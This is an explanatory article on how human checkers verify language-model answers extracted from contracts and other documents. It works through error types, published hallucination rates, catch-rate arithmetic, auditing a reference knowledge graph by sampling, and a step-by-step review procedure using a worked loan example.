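# Checking language-model answers by hand against reference data and source documents: errors caught, errors left and cost

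## What is checked, what counts as an error, and how a check is scored

Organisations use large language models to extract facts from documents that people would need a long time to read, such as contracts, medical records, company reports and research papers. The model usually gets the same list of questions for every document. For loan agreements, the questions might ask for the maturity date, the interest rate, the governing law and the names of any guarantors. Some of the answers are wrong, so a person, the checker, then reviews them. The checker judges only whether each answer matches what the document contains.

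A checker can compare an answer with the source text, the original document from which the model drew it. The organisation may also keep a reference knowledge graph, a trusted store of facts written as triples (subject, relation and object).

Under an invented agreement, Loan 12, the borrower must repay everything on 1 March 2030. Asked when the loan matures, a model answers that it matures on 1 March 2030 and that the borrower has the right to extend it by a year. This answer contains two claims, where a claim is the smallest part of an answer that can be true or false by itself. The lender's graph contains the triple "Loan 12, matures on, 1 March 2030", which confirms the first claim. It contains nothing about extensions, so the checker has to open the agreement to check the second claim. Under the agreement, the borrower may request an extension and the lender may refuse. The second claim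 is therefore wrong, which makes the whole answer wrong. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to short factual answers, so a false detail makes a response wrong even if its core is correct.

A claim whose triple is missing from the graph is unsupported, but it may still be true. Valjakka and colleagues therefore test faithfulness and factual correctness separately. An answer fails on faithfulness if any claim in it lacks support in the reference. It fails on factual correctness only if a claim contradicts the reference or is a specific statement that is untrue. A true detail that the reference leaves out fails the first test and passes the second. When they compared automatic graders with human labels on 900 question-and-answer pairs, graders told to look for faithfulness tended to mark correct answers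 as wrong. In contract work, a claim checked against the source text fails if it lacks support, since the job is to report what the contract contains. A claim checked against a graph does not fail for that reason alone, because the fact may never have been entered.

### Kinds of error

Researchers call a claim a hallucination when the source text contradicts it or does not support it. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, call the contradicted kind intrinsic and the unsupported kind extrinsic, and note that an extrinsic hallucination can still be true. A checker needs finer categories because different errors require different checks. Here are five kinds of error, all from Loan 12.

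| Kind of error | What the agreement contains | What the model answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fabricated value | No rate for late payment | "Late payments bear interest at 2%." |
| Right value from the wrong place | Maturity on 1 March 2030; a recital gives 30 June 2024 for an earlier loan | "The loan matures on 30 June 2024." |
| Wrong application of a definition | A definition of "Business Day" that excludes London bank holidays | A payment date that falls on a London bank holiday |
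| Overstated interpretation | A right to request an extension | "The borrower has the right to extend." |
| Omission | Two guarantors | The name of one |

The omission differs from the other errors because everything in the answer is true, so a checker who tests only the answer's claims will pass it. To find the omission, someone has to read the agreement and look for what the answer left out.

Studies define and score errors differently. Spörer (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, tested twenty models on questions about company annual reports and counted a number copied from the wrong row or year of a table as an error but not as a hallucination. An incomplete list of key financial figures could pass if it had at least 60% of the figures in the reference answer and all the headline ones. Changing either rule would change the published rates without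 any change in the models.

Definitions cause trouble for graders too. One of Spörer's questions asked about Unilever's business segments in 2021. The reference answer listed five strategic growth areas, but the passages supplied to the models also contained the three formal reporting segments, and only 2 of the 20 models gave the expected answer. Arguably the question was at least partly at fault, because it did not specify what "segment" meant. A checker who meets this case in real work cannot grade the answer until someone decides which meaning is intended.

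Models also do badly on statements that a document does not mention. In *Breaking Bureaucracy* (2026), an evaluation of open models on contract review, Qwen-3.5 27B had to decide whether each contract supports a statement, contradicts it or does not mention it. Statements that the contract did not mention made up 43% of the questions but about 62% of the errors (roughly 265 of about 430).

Overstated interpretation is harder to spot than a wrong date because it sounds plausible. It was the main finding of *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, an audit by Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025). They gathered 300 documents on the legal fight over banning TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers. They put five questions to three tools that journalists use. ChatGPT and Gemini are general assistants, and NotebookLM is a Google product that answers from uploaded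 documents and cites them. The questions ranged from very broad (the dominant arguments for a ban) to a request for particular testimony with page numbers. The tools received 10, 100 or all 300 documents, but ChatGPT accepted no more than 100, so there were 40 responses in all. One of the three researchers reviewed them sentence by sentence.

Twelve of the 40 responses (30%) contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM. The main problem was that the tools confidently described a document's purpose or audience without support from the document, or stated one senator's opinion as fact. In one response ChatGPT presented the possible ban as retaliation for Chinese policy, an idea absent from the document it cited. Made-up names and numbers were less common, though the tools did invent several quotations.

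The errors came in clusters. Gemini responses with any hallucinations had 4 on average, NotebookLM responses 3 and ChatGPT responses 1.5. The paper's methods section lists 10 responses for ChatGPT and 15 for Gemini, but the results text swaps these numbers. The rates are 40% either way. The methods section is probably right, since its numbers imply 36 hallucinations in total, which fits the paper's statement that the 5 most serious ones made up 14%. Because errors cluster, a checker who finds one has reason to read the rest of that response more slowly.

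The audit is small, and Hagar and colleagues describe its findings as directional. NotebookLM's 13% is 2 responses out of 15, which is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 40%. The audit is also old for this field. The researchers ran it in July and August 2025, using GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for the two general assistants.

### How often current models are wrong

*Same Scores, Different Decisions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent match to a contract-checking job. Ten models each judged the same 17 statements against 123 contracts, making 2,091 judgements per model. As in the Qwen test, they labelled each statement as supported, contradicted or not mentioned. Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview was right 83.21% of the time, Claude-Sonnet-5 82.40% and GPT-6-Astra 81.83%, so these strong 2026 models were wrong about one time in six. Some of those apparent errors may come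 from the answer key, which Zhang and colleagues took from the original dataset without new human labelling.

Asking the model again did not help much. On 93 of the contracts, Zhang and colleagues asked each of four models about one statement twelve times, with some variation in how they asked. Claude-Sonnet-5 gave the same wrong answer all twelve times for 6 of the 93. Taking the majority of three answers changed the models' accuracy by between −1.02 and +0.36 percentage points. An organisation therefore cannot treat getting the same answer repeatedly from a model as a check.

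Other tests give error rates from near zero to more than half, largely because they count different things. In Spörer's test on annual reports, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, answered 88.4% of questions correctly and completely. People who worked without time pressure and were told to double-check managed 82.8%. Hallucination rates ran from 0.08% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 13.0% for Mistral 3, compared with 2.8% for the people. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was right only 76.6% of the time, so a buyer who saw only its hallucination rate would badly underestimate the work left for the checker. The model figures also leave out questions for which the search software failed to find the right passages. In those cases, average accuracy fell from 77.9% to 12.0%.

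*LegalHalluLens* (2026) shows a similar gap, apparently between finding a clause and reporting it correctly. Four models were 85.6% to 89.0% accurate on 510 contracts, but made content errors in 50.9% to 56.5% of the clauses they detected.

Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, measured fabrication separately by adding trap questions about things the documents did not contain. The documents were generated from a database of invented facts, so the right answers were known in advance. With about 32,000 tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one), the best of 35 models with downloadable weights invented an answer to 1.19% of the trap questions, and other strong models to 5–7%. At 200,000 tokens, every model tested invented answers more than 10% of the time. Being good at finding facts did little to prevent fabrication. Qwen3 235B-A22B scored about 90%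 overall on the shorter texts but still invented answers to more than a fifth of the trap questions.

Error rates also depend on the unit being scored. In *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), a model makes one yes-or-no judgement about a supplied text in each round. Five leading models erred in 0–3.5% of rounds, though Claude Opus 5 erred in 3.3–20.8%. Error rates are higher for whole summaries. Vectara, a company that sells hallucination-detection software, runs its detector over summaries of more than 7,700 articles and counts a summary as hallucinated if it scores below a threshold. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4 all had hallucination rates above 10%. On the document-grounding part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), which scores long responses, GPT-5 scored 69.6% and Gemini 3 Pro 69.0%.

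If each claim has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, then an answer with 20 claims has an 18% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.99²⁰). The same model can therefore be correctly reported as having an error rate of 1% per claim or 18% per answer. Before using any published rate, an organisation has to know whether it refers to claims, answers or whole documents.

### Scoring the check

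Four quantities describe a check. All of them here refer to answers, not claims.

- Error prevalence is the share of model answers that are wrong before anyone checks them.
- The catch rate is the share of wrong answers that the checker marks as wrong.
- The false alarm rate is the share of correct answers that the checker marks as wrong.
- The residual error rate is the share of all answers still wrong after checking and correction.

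Valjakka and colleagues score automatic graders with equivalent measures that have different names. Their false-positive rate is the false alarm rate, and their false-negative rate is one minus the catch rate.

The residual error rate follows from the first two quantities. Out of *N* answers, *N* × prevalence are wrong. The checker catches a share of those equal to the catch rate and misses the rest. If the checker corrects every caught error properly, and no false alarm leads to a correct answer being spoiled, then the missed errors are the only ones left. Dividing them by *N* gives:

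residual error rate = error prevalence × (1 − catch rate)

In our running example, an organisation has 500 contracts and asks 20 questions about each, which makes 10,000 answers. We assume that 5% of the answers are wrong, the catch rate is 75%, the false alarm rate is 10% and each check takes 45 seconds. We chose values near those that researchers have measured, using experiments with planted errors for the catch and false alarm rates and timings of checkers at work. The 5% is within the range of the error rates above, though Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that it is too low if the questions call for legal judgement.

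With these inputs, 500 answers are wrong. The checker catches 375 and misses 125, so 1.25% of all answers are still wrong after the check. The checker also flags 950 of the 9,500 correct answers, so only 28% of the 1,325 flags point to a real error. This share is low because correct answers outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so even a 10% false alarm rate produces more flags than the errors do.

The result depends heavily on prevalence, as the same checker's results at three levels show:

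| Error prevalence | Wrong answers | Caught | Missed | Residual error rate | Correct answers flagged | Share of flags that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 100 | 75 | 25 | 0.25% | 990 | 7% |
| 5% | 500 | 375 | 125 | 1.25% | 950 | 28% |
| 18% | 1,800 | 1,350 | 450 | 4.5% | 820 | 62% |

The error rate in the bottom row is close to that of GPT-6-Astra on the 123 contracts. The catch rate is fixed at 75% in every row, which is a simplification because a person who sees one error in a hundred answers may not stay as alert as one who sees eighteen.

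The formula also understates the errors that remain, because it assumes that the checker corrects every caught error and leaves the answer unchanged after every false alarm. Suppose instead that the checker replaces 5% of the caught errors with another wrong answer, and changes a correct answer to a wrong one in 5% of the false alarms. The first mistake leaves about 19 errors in place and the second creates about 48 new ones, which raises the total from 125 to roughly 192, or 1.9% of answers. Most of the added errors come from false alarms because false alarms outnumber caught errors.

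The 1.25% error rate can also understate the problem for someone who relies on whole contracts. If the remaining errors were independent, about 22% of the contracts (111 of 500) would still have at least one wrong answer after the check. If they clustered, as errors did within the responses that Hagar and colleagues read, fewer contracts would be affected, but some of those would have several wrong answers.

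## Preparing the reference knowledge graph and measuring its own errors

A reference graph contains errors too, and an organisation needs to know roughly how many before using the graph to judge a model's answers. The number depends partly on how the organisation built the graph.

### Building the graph

Staff can enter triples by hand, such as the maturity date and guarantors of each loan when the parties sign it. This is slow, but the entries do not depend on any model. If the lender already keeps a loan register, a program can turn each row into triples by fixed rules, though any mistakes in the register will pass into the graph. A model can also read the documents and draft triples for people to approve. *Reflexive Composition* (Mehta, 2025) describes such a system and reports that its F1 score for extracting facts rose from 0.65 to 0.80. F1 combines the share of extracted facts that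 are correct with the share of available facts that the system finds.

Large graphs often mix these methods. Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications*, first converted over four million database records about climate simulations by fixed rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro then drafted 39,964 triples from 2,000 papers, quoting a passage meant to support each one. A program discarded 11,050 triples that did not fit the graph's schema, the list of kinds of fact the graph can hold. Another program rejected 1,014 more because it could not find the quoted passage in the paper. Gemini 2.5 Flash then checked whether the passage supported the triple and rejected 4,573, leaving 23,327. Drafting the triples cost about $400 and the Flash checks about $3. People labelled a sample of 1,000 draft triples but did not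 approve triples one by one.

A correct fact can be attached to the wrong entity. ACCESS-ESM1 and ACCESS-ESM1.5 are different climate models with nearly identical names, so Acharya and colleagues matched official model names by spelling rather than by similarity in meaning, which is a looser test. A lender with a Loan 12 and a Loan 12A needs the same precaution.

### What each triple should carry

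A bare triple gives a checker no way to find out where it came from. For Loan 12, a usable entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Triple | Loan 12, matures on, 1 March 2030 |
| Document | Loan 12 facility agreement |
| Passage | Clause 7.1, with its exact wording |
| Version | As signed, before any amendment |
| Dates | Agreement dated 1 March 2025; triple entered 4 March 2025 |

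If the parties amend the agreement in 2027 to move the maturity date to 1 March 2031, a model that reads the amended agreement will answer 2031, while the graph still contains 2030. The checker can see from the version field that the triple is out of date, and so won't mistake the correct answer for an error.

Public knowledge graphs often omit the source of a statement or details such as the year of an award. Wikidata, the free graph that supports Wikipedia, lets editors add both. Adam and Kliegr (2024), in *Traceable LLM-based validation of statements in knowledge graphs*, found 53 Wikidata statements about the former Czech president Václav Havel that had no source even though Wikidata's rules required one.

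For each relation drawn from the literature, the climate graph lists the identifier of every paper that stated it and the passage from each. About 11% of these relations appear in two or more papers. The additional papers are weaker confirmation than they seem, because the graph does not distinguish a paper that introduced a finding from one that repeated it. A lender would have the same problem if it counted an agreement and a summary sheet copied from it as two sources.

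### Why a missing triple does not make an answer false

Under the closed-world assumption, anything absent from a store of facts is false. This works for an airline's passenger list, since someone not on the list has no booking. Under the open-world assumption, a missing fact is unknown. A reference graph usually needs the open-world assumption, because nobody has entered everything the documents contain.

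Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as judge, marked 14,503 of the triples rejected from the climate graph as correct. Most of these (10,326) were left out only because they did not fit the schema. For example, one paper stated that the climate model MRI-CGCM3 produces a wind variable. The schema allowed only a component of a climate model to produce a variable, so the program dropped the triple. Under the closed-world assumption, a checker would have marked an answer containing this fact as wrong.

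An item's absence from the graph can be stronger evidence against an answer for some relations than for others. For 139 papers, Acharya and colleagues had lists of climate models, experiments and other items that each paper's authors had selected on a form. The system extracted 97% of the listed climate models that appeared in the papers' text, but only 55% of the listed "activities" (coordinated modelling efforts or scientific campaigns) that did. A missing climate model was therefore a much better reason for suspicion than a missing activity. If a lender releases money only after staff have entered every guarantor, a guarantor missing from the graph is a good reason to doubt an answer that names them, but the checker should still open the agreement before marking the answer wrong.

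A graph can also contain true facts that the document lacks. Only about 51% of the items on the authors' lists appeared in the text of their papers. Similarly, a lender's graph might include a guarantor who joined under a separate deed. An answer that names this guarantor would match the graph but misreport what the loan agreement contains.

### When an answer and the graph disagree

Suppose the graph has a triple for each of the 10,000 answers in the running example. As before, 5% of the answers are wrong, and suppose 2% of the triples are wrong, independently of the answers. Then 490 of the 500 wrong answers are paired with a correct triple, and 190 of the 9,500 correct answers are paired with a wrong one. That makes 680 disagreements, and in 190 of them (28%) the graph is wrong and the answer is right. This count leaves out the 10 cases where both are wrong, because they appear as disagreements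 only if the two mistakes differ.

If *p* is the share of wrong answers and *q* the share of wrong triples, then:

share of disagreements where the graph is wrong = *q*(1 − *p*) / [*q*(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *q*)]

The share rises steeply as models improve:

| Wrong answers | Answer wrong, triple right | Answer right, triple wrong | Share where the graph is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18% | 1,764 | 164 | 9% |
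| 5% | 490 | 190 | 28% |
| 1% | 98 | 198 | 67% |

Switching to a better model reduces the model's mistakes but not the graph's. If the lender replaced every conflicting answer with the value in the graph, its final error rate would be the graph's 2%. That would reduce the errors of a model that is wrong 5% of the time but double those of a model that is wrong 1% of the time. A disagreement is therefore a reason to read the source text.

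Many graphs have error rates above 2%. *Efficient Knowledge Graph Accuracy Evaluation* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2019) used hand-labelled samples from two public graphs. About 1% of the triples were wrong in the sample from YAGO, a general-knowledge graph, and 9% were wrong in a sample of sports triples from NELL. If 9% of triples and 5% of answers were wrong, the graph would be wrong in about 65% of the cases where it disagreed with an answer.

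### When the graph and the answer share a mistake

These calculations assume that errors in the graph and in the answers are independent. That is unlikely if the lender built the graph with the model that now answers the questions, or with a similar one. If a model takes the earlier loan's maturity date from the recital in Loan 12 both when it drafts the triple and when it answers the question, the wrong answer will match the graph. Zhang and colleagues found that models can repeat a mistake when asked about the same statement several times.

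Suppose that 100 of the 200 wrong triples contain the same mistake as the corresponding answer. The number of disagreements then falls from 680 to 500, even though the numbers of wrong answers and wrong triples stay the same. The 100 answers that share a mistake with their triple look confirmed, so staff who review only the disagreements can catch at most 400 of the 500 wrong answers.

The climate study carried some of this risk because Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the triples, and Gemini 2.5 Flash both filtered them and scored the result. Flash rated 98.96% of the surviving triples as correct. That score seems not to have been much inflated, since a majority of the three annotators accepted 625 of 631 surviving triples (99.0%). However, the annotators judged each triple against its quoted paragraph, so they could have accepted a triple whose passage came from the wrong part of a document, like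 the recital in Loan 12.

Building the graph with a different company's model may reduce the errors that the graph and the answers share, but different models can make mistakes on the same passages. Taking the reference facts from records that people made without a model is safer. If that is impossible, someone should check a random sample of the agreements between graph and answer against the source text. Blind extraction suits this check because the person finds the fact in the source before seeing the model's answer, and so does not start from the shared mistake.

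### Matching quoted passages to the source

Acharya and colleagues also measured how often the quoted spans appeared in the papers. They converted each PDF to text with olmOCR 2, then used the string-matching library RapidFuzz to score how closely each span matched the text, from 0 to 100. They counted a span as hallucinated if its score fell below a threshold.

| Similarity threshold | Unmatched, all spans | Unmatched, leaving out interpretations of tables and figures |
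| --- | --- | --- |
| 80 | 7.74% | 1.44% |
| 75 | 6.79% | 1.04% |
| 70 | 6.14% | 0.63% |

Most of the failures came from tables and figures, which Gemini and olmOCR 2 converted to text differently. An unmatched span may therefore result from the file conversion, so a checker should look at the original page before calling the quotation invented. The rates also seem to depend on details of the set-up. In the study's main run, the matching step alone would have rejected 1,578 of the 39,964 drafts (3.9%), lower than any of the rates for all spans.

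A sentence can get a high similarity score even when an important word is wrong. "The loan matures on 1 March 2030" and "The loan matures on 1 March 2031" score about 97 on RapidFuzz's basic measure, well above all three thresholds.

Even an exact quotation may not support its triple. In the climate study, 27,900 triples fitted the schema and had a span that the program could find, but the judge marked 94.72% of them as correct. The other 1,470 or so had a real passage that did not support them. The matching step had raised accuracy only slightly, from 94.29%. Most of the later improvement came when Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each span supported its triple. Similarly, an exact quotation of Loan 12's extension clause would not support a triple that gives the borrower a right to extend.

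The judge has the opposite weakness. It receives only the triple and the quoted passage, so it could approve a triple based on a passage that is not in the document. Someone has to check both that the passage is in the document and that it supports the triple.

Automatic judges can also reject many good triples. Of the human-labelled drafts that Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected, 79% were correct by majority vote. In an older test, Adam and Kliegr asked Llama 3 70B whether passages from biomedical abstracts directly proved 1,719 true and 1,719 false statements. When the model confirmed a statement, it was right 88% of the time, but it confirmed only 44% of the true ones. Llama 3 is long out of date, so these figures are a poor guide to current models.

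### Auditing the graph by sampling

To estimate a graph's error rate, an auditor draws triples at random, checks each one against its source and calculates the share that are correct. The auditor keeps drawing until the margin of error is small enough. Gao and colleagues modelled the time this takes as:

time = (number of entities × 45 seconds) + (number of triples × 25 seconds)

An entity is the thing a triple is about, such as Loan 12. In the formula, 45 seconds is the time to identify an entity, and 25 seconds is the time to verify one fact about it. (The 45 seconds per answer in the running example is a separate figure.) Gao and colleagues obtained these constants by timing people who checked facts from a graph about films and television. Checking 174 facts about 174 different entities took 3.53 hours, while checking 178 facts about 24 entities took 1.4 hours. The formula gives 3.38 and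 1.54 hours. The paper prints 3.86 instead of 3.38 because of an arithmetic slip.

Marchesin and Silvello (2024), in *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Knowledge Graph Accuracy*, used the same constants but did not time new checkers. The constants may be too low for contracts, where identifying the entity means finding the right version of the right agreement. If that takes several minutes, checking several facts per loan saves even more time.

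Grouping has a drawback, because facts about one entity tend to be right or wrong together. If someone entered Loan 12 from an outdated draft, several of its triples may be wrong, and a fifth fact about it tells the auditor less than a first fact about another loan. Statisticians describe this with a correlation, ρ. An auditor who checks *m* facts per entity needs about 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times as many facts for the same precision. With ρ set at 0.1 for illustration, the costs are:

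| Facts checked per loan | Seconds per fact | Facts needed, relative to one per loan | Relative cost for equal precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 70 | 1.0 | 70 |
| 3 | 40 | 1.2 | 48 |
| 5 | 34 | 1.4 | 48 |
| 10 | 29.5 | 1.9 | 56 |

Costs in this example are lowest within the range of three to five facts per entity, which Gao and colleagues recommend from their experiments. Their method picks entities with a probability proportional to their number of triples, then picks a few triples at random from each, so a loan with 40 triples is twice as likely to be picked as a loan with 20. Averaging the accuracies of the sampled loans therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the whole graph's accuracy.

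Grouping cut the time by 60% on the film and television graph and by an estimated 20% on NELL, where most entities have only a few facts. It made almost no difference on YAGO, which is so accurate that an audit needed only 20 to 30 triples to reach the target margin. In *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Named Entity Linking Quality*, Martinelli, Marchesin and Silvello (2026) audited 11,184 automatic links between terms in medical abstracts and entries in standard vocabularies. By grouping identical terms, they used about 29% less expert time than the same number of links drawn at random would have needed. They checked 2,749 links and estimated accuracy at 91.5%, plus or minus 4.7 percentage points. A simple random sample of about 130 links would normally be enough for that margin.

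Martinelli and colleagues also formed their groups without using the links they were judging. A lender should likewise avoid estimating the graph's error rate from disagreements between the graph and the model. In the running example, the graph is wrong in 28% of the disagreements but only 2% of all triples.

The usual formula for a margin of error breaks down on accurate graphs. If an auditor checks 30 triples and finds all 30 correct, it gives a margin of zero, as if the graph were certainly perfect. Marchesin and Silvello simulated 1,000 audits of each graph, using simple random samples and the usual 95% intervals. The intervals contained the true accuracy only 20% of the time for YAGO and 82% for NELL. They recommend the Wilson interval instead:

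[*a* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *a* is the share of sampled triples that are correct, *n* is the number checked and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. When the auditor groups facts by entity, they have to divide *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. For 30 correct triples out of 30, the Wilson interval runs from 89% to 100%. If the triples in the climate study can be treated as a simple random sample, the interval for its 625 correct out of 631 runs from about 97.9% to 99.6%, so the graph's error rate could be between about 0.4% and 2.1%.

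The number of triples to check hardly depends on the size of the graph. At about 90% accuracy, Marchesin and Silvello needed roughly 100 to 130 triples for a margin of 5 points, whether the graph had 1,860 triples or 101 million. But that margin is too wide for a lender that needs to know whether 2% or 6% of its triples are wrong. To estimate a 2% error rate to within 1 point, the lender would need to check about 750 independently drawn triples, which would take nearly 15 hours at 70 seconds each. If it checked five facts per loan, with ρ at 0.1, it would need more triples, about 1,050 from 210 loans, but only about 10 hours.

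An audit also goes out of date as the graph grows. Gao and colleagues show how to keep the earlier results and sample only from each new batch of triples. This saves time, but a first estimate that is wrong by chance can distort later ones. Their method covers only additions, so when an amendment changes a loan's maturity date, the auditor has to check that triple again.

The audit gives an average error rate but does not locate the wrong triples outside the sample. If the lender can repair only some of them, it also has to decide which errors matter most. *When Does Better Confidence Improve a Knowledge-Graph Audit?* (2026) examines this problem for a fixed repair budget.

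## Comparing an answer with the graph and the original text, step by step

A checker with a reference graph can look up a triple in seconds, but has to read the source text to know what the contract contains. The first pass runs from the answer to the evidence:

1. Split the answer into claims.
2. Match the names, dates and units in each claim to those in the graph.
3. Look up the triple.
4. Open the source passage and read around it.
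5. Decide whether the claim is right.
6. Record the evidence.
7. Send unresolved cases to adjudication, where another person rules on them.

A second pass then runs from the evidence back to the answer, to find omissions.

Suppose the lender asks when Loan 12 matures and whether that date can change. The model answers, "Loan 12 matures on 1 March 2030. The borrower may request a one-year extension." The answer is based only on the original agreement. In a 2027 amendment letter, the parties moved the maturity date to 1 March 2031, and this time staff updated the graph.

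### From the answer to the evidence

The answer about Loan 12 splits easily into two claims, but some claims are harder to notice. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) had people label answers sentence by sentence against articles. Their guidelines give the example of a sentence that reports Pete Docter's remarks about a film and calls him the chief creative officer of Pixar. The article contained the remarks but not the job title, so the right label was "not mentioned".

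A false claim can also come from the question. *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that was asked what year the poet Nizar Qabbani graduated from Cairo University. It answered 1945, which was the right year, but Qabbani graduated from the University of Damascus, so the answer counted as a hallucination. A checker should therefore add the question's assumptions to the list of claims, such as the assumption in "Which bank guarantees Loan 12?" that a bank guarantees the loan.

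Matching names to the graph can fail without warning. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes software that answers food-science questions from a graph built from over 155,000 papers. The software compares the spelling of each name with the graph's entries and takes the closest one, however poor the match. When someone asked why spinach is good for gout, it matched gout but did not recognise spinach as something to look up. A failed match looks the same as a missing triple, so the checker should search for a guarantor's former and abbreviated names before concluding that the graph has nothing on the company.

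Dates and units need the same care. An interest margin of 2% matches a triple that gives 200 basis points. The date 01/03/2030 means 1 March in London but 3 January in New York. If the agreement sets maturity at five years after signing, the checker has to count from the signing date, 1 March 2025. Chen and colleagues' guidelines allow such calculations if the document gives a date to count from.

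The checker then compares all three parts of the triple with the claim. "Alder Ltd, guarantees, Loan 12" does not confirm that Alder Ltd borrowed the money.

For the maturity date, the source passage is clause 7.1, but the checker also needs the definitions it uses, the clauses it refers to and any amendments. Finding the right numbers is not enough, as another of Chen and colleagues' examples shows. According to the answer, the United States water polo team scored on 3 of its 5 shots with an extra player. The supplied text broke off after the 3, and the 5 appeared elsewhere as the team's total number of goals. A checker who searched only for the two numbers would have found both, but the right label was again "not mentioned". The guidelines also warn against relying on highlighted quotations alone, because the relevant information may be elsewhere in the article.

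### Deciding what to do

The graph and the text can each confirm a claim, conflict with it or have nothing on it, which gives nine cases.

| | Text supports the claim | Text contradicts the claim | Text does not mention the claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Triple matches** | Accept the claim and record the passage. | Check for an amendment. If there is none, correct the answer from the text and report the triple. | Open the document that the triple cites. Accept the claim only if the question covers that document. |
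| **Triple differs** | Check which version each comes from. Correct the answer if the text is out of date; otherwise accept it and report the triple. | Correct the answer from the text, after checking that the text is current. Report the triple if it differs from the text too. | Mark the claim as unsupported. Use the graph's value only after finding it in a document that the question covers. |
| **No triple** | Accept the claim on the strength of the text. | Correct the answer from the text, after checking for amendments. | Search the definitions, schedules and amendments. If nothing turns up, mark the claim as unsupported. |

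The maturity date of Loan 12 falls in the middle row, under "Text supports the claim". The agreement gives 1 March 2030, but the graph gives 1 March 2031. The checker opens the amendment letter that the triple cites and finds that both parties signed it and that it replaces the date in clause 7.1. The checker therefore corrects the answer to 1 March 2031.

The model reported its document accurately, so the checker should record the cause as a missing document. Other answers about Loan 12, or about other amended loans, may be out of date for the same reason. The answer 2030 would have been right if the lender had asked only what the agreement provided at signing, or if the letter had turned out to be an unsigned draft. In the second case, the triple would have needed correcting. When documents conflict, Chen and colleagues tell their annotators to consider the source and its authority as well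 as how recent it is.

The claim about the extension has no triple. Clause 7.2 allows the borrower to request one, so the checker accepts the claim for now.

Even when the triple matches, the checker still has to read the text, because the graph and the answer can share a mistake.

"Not mentioned" is the hardest verdict to reach because the checker has to rely on a search instead of a passage. Six people with food-science experience used Lee and colleagues' software, and some recognised from their own knowledge that the graph was incomplete. But they could not notice a missing fact if the software had not retrieved it and they did not already know it. Someone checking an answer against a contract has an easier task because they can search the whole text.

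For each claim, the record should contain the triple and its version, the clause and its exact wording, the decision and the checker's name. A "not mentioned" verdict has no wording to copy, so the checker should list the sections and search terms tried so that a second person can judge how thorough the search was.

### From the evidence back to the answer

Both claims about Loan 12 have now gone through the first pass, but the answer still omits two conditions in clause 7.2. The borrower must request an extension at least 90 days before maturity, and the lender may refuse. To find these omissions, the checker has to start from the clause, list what a complete answer would contain and compare that list with the answer.

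The graph helps the checker find facts missing from an answer if staff routinely enter that kind of fact. A search for every guarantor of Loan 12 returns two names, so an answer that gives only one is incomplete. The graph may also lack a guarantor, so the checker still has to read the list of parties in the agreement. To find missing conditions and exceptions, the checker can search the text for phrases such as "subject to", "provided that", "unless" and "except".

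The lender has to decide in advance what a complete answer includes, because otherwise a strict checker could count every unmentioned detail as an omission. The question here was whether the maturity date can change, so the lender's right to refuse clearly belongs in the answer, but the 90-day notice period is more debatable.

*Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* compared two AI tools with human reviewers, using a scoring sheet that covered both relevant data the tool had missed and data it had returned that nobody had asked for. The sheet had separate options for one missing item and for several. A third researcher settled any discrepancies.

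Omissions can make up a large share of the errors. *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a case study in health economics and outcomes research, scored AI-assisted extraction from published studies. On average, 13.35% of the extractions were incorrect, 5.28% were incomplete and 7.92% were missing, so incomplete and missing extractions made up about half of the errors.

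If the same were true of the 500 wrong answers in the running example, 250 would be omissions. A checker who caught 75% of the other errors but never made the reverse pass would catch about 188 and miss 312, leaving an error rate of 3.1% instead of 1.25%. This estimate is somewhat pessimistic, since most checkers would search the contract if an answer were completely blank, but they would have less reason to do so if it named one of two guarantors.

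### A working example: OpenSanctions

OpenSanctions maintains an open database of sanctioned people and companies, and of others that investigators may want to screen. Many regulators announce enforcement actions in press releases, so OpenSanctions uses a model to extract names, addresses, identity numbers and associates from these into fixed fields. OpenSanctions' *Here's everything that goes wrong when AI does text extraction* describes how analysts check every extraction. An analyst sees the source and the extracted data side by side, edits the data if necessary and then accepts it. OpenSanctions keeps the corrections as examples for testing and improving the system.

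Different mistakes call for different parts of the procedure. In one case, the model invented a birth date, a birthplace and a family relationship. An analyst who looks for these values in the source will not find them. In another, the model created an entry for a person the article did not name, although its instructions were to leave such people out. The analyst would delete that entry before accepting the rest.

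The model also sometimes drops "jr" from a name. If a list contains both a father and a son, someone could then mistake one for the other, so the analyst has to compare the whole name. Another record was correct except for a missing "doing business as" name. An analyst who checks only the filled-in fields would pass that record, and someone screening the company under its trading name might then find nothing.

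Some of OpenSanctions' datasets need a handful of corrections and others need hundreds. These counts show how much work the analysts do, but not how many errors they miss.

### What the graph adds for a human checker

The graph is best for catching wrong parties, dates and amounts, because a triple gives the checker the expected value to compare with the claim. It is much weaker on conditions, exceptions and context, which rarely fit into a subject, a relation and an object. For example, "Loan 12, has extension option, one year" is true but omits the lender's right to refuse, so the checker needs the original text to catch an answer that omits it too.

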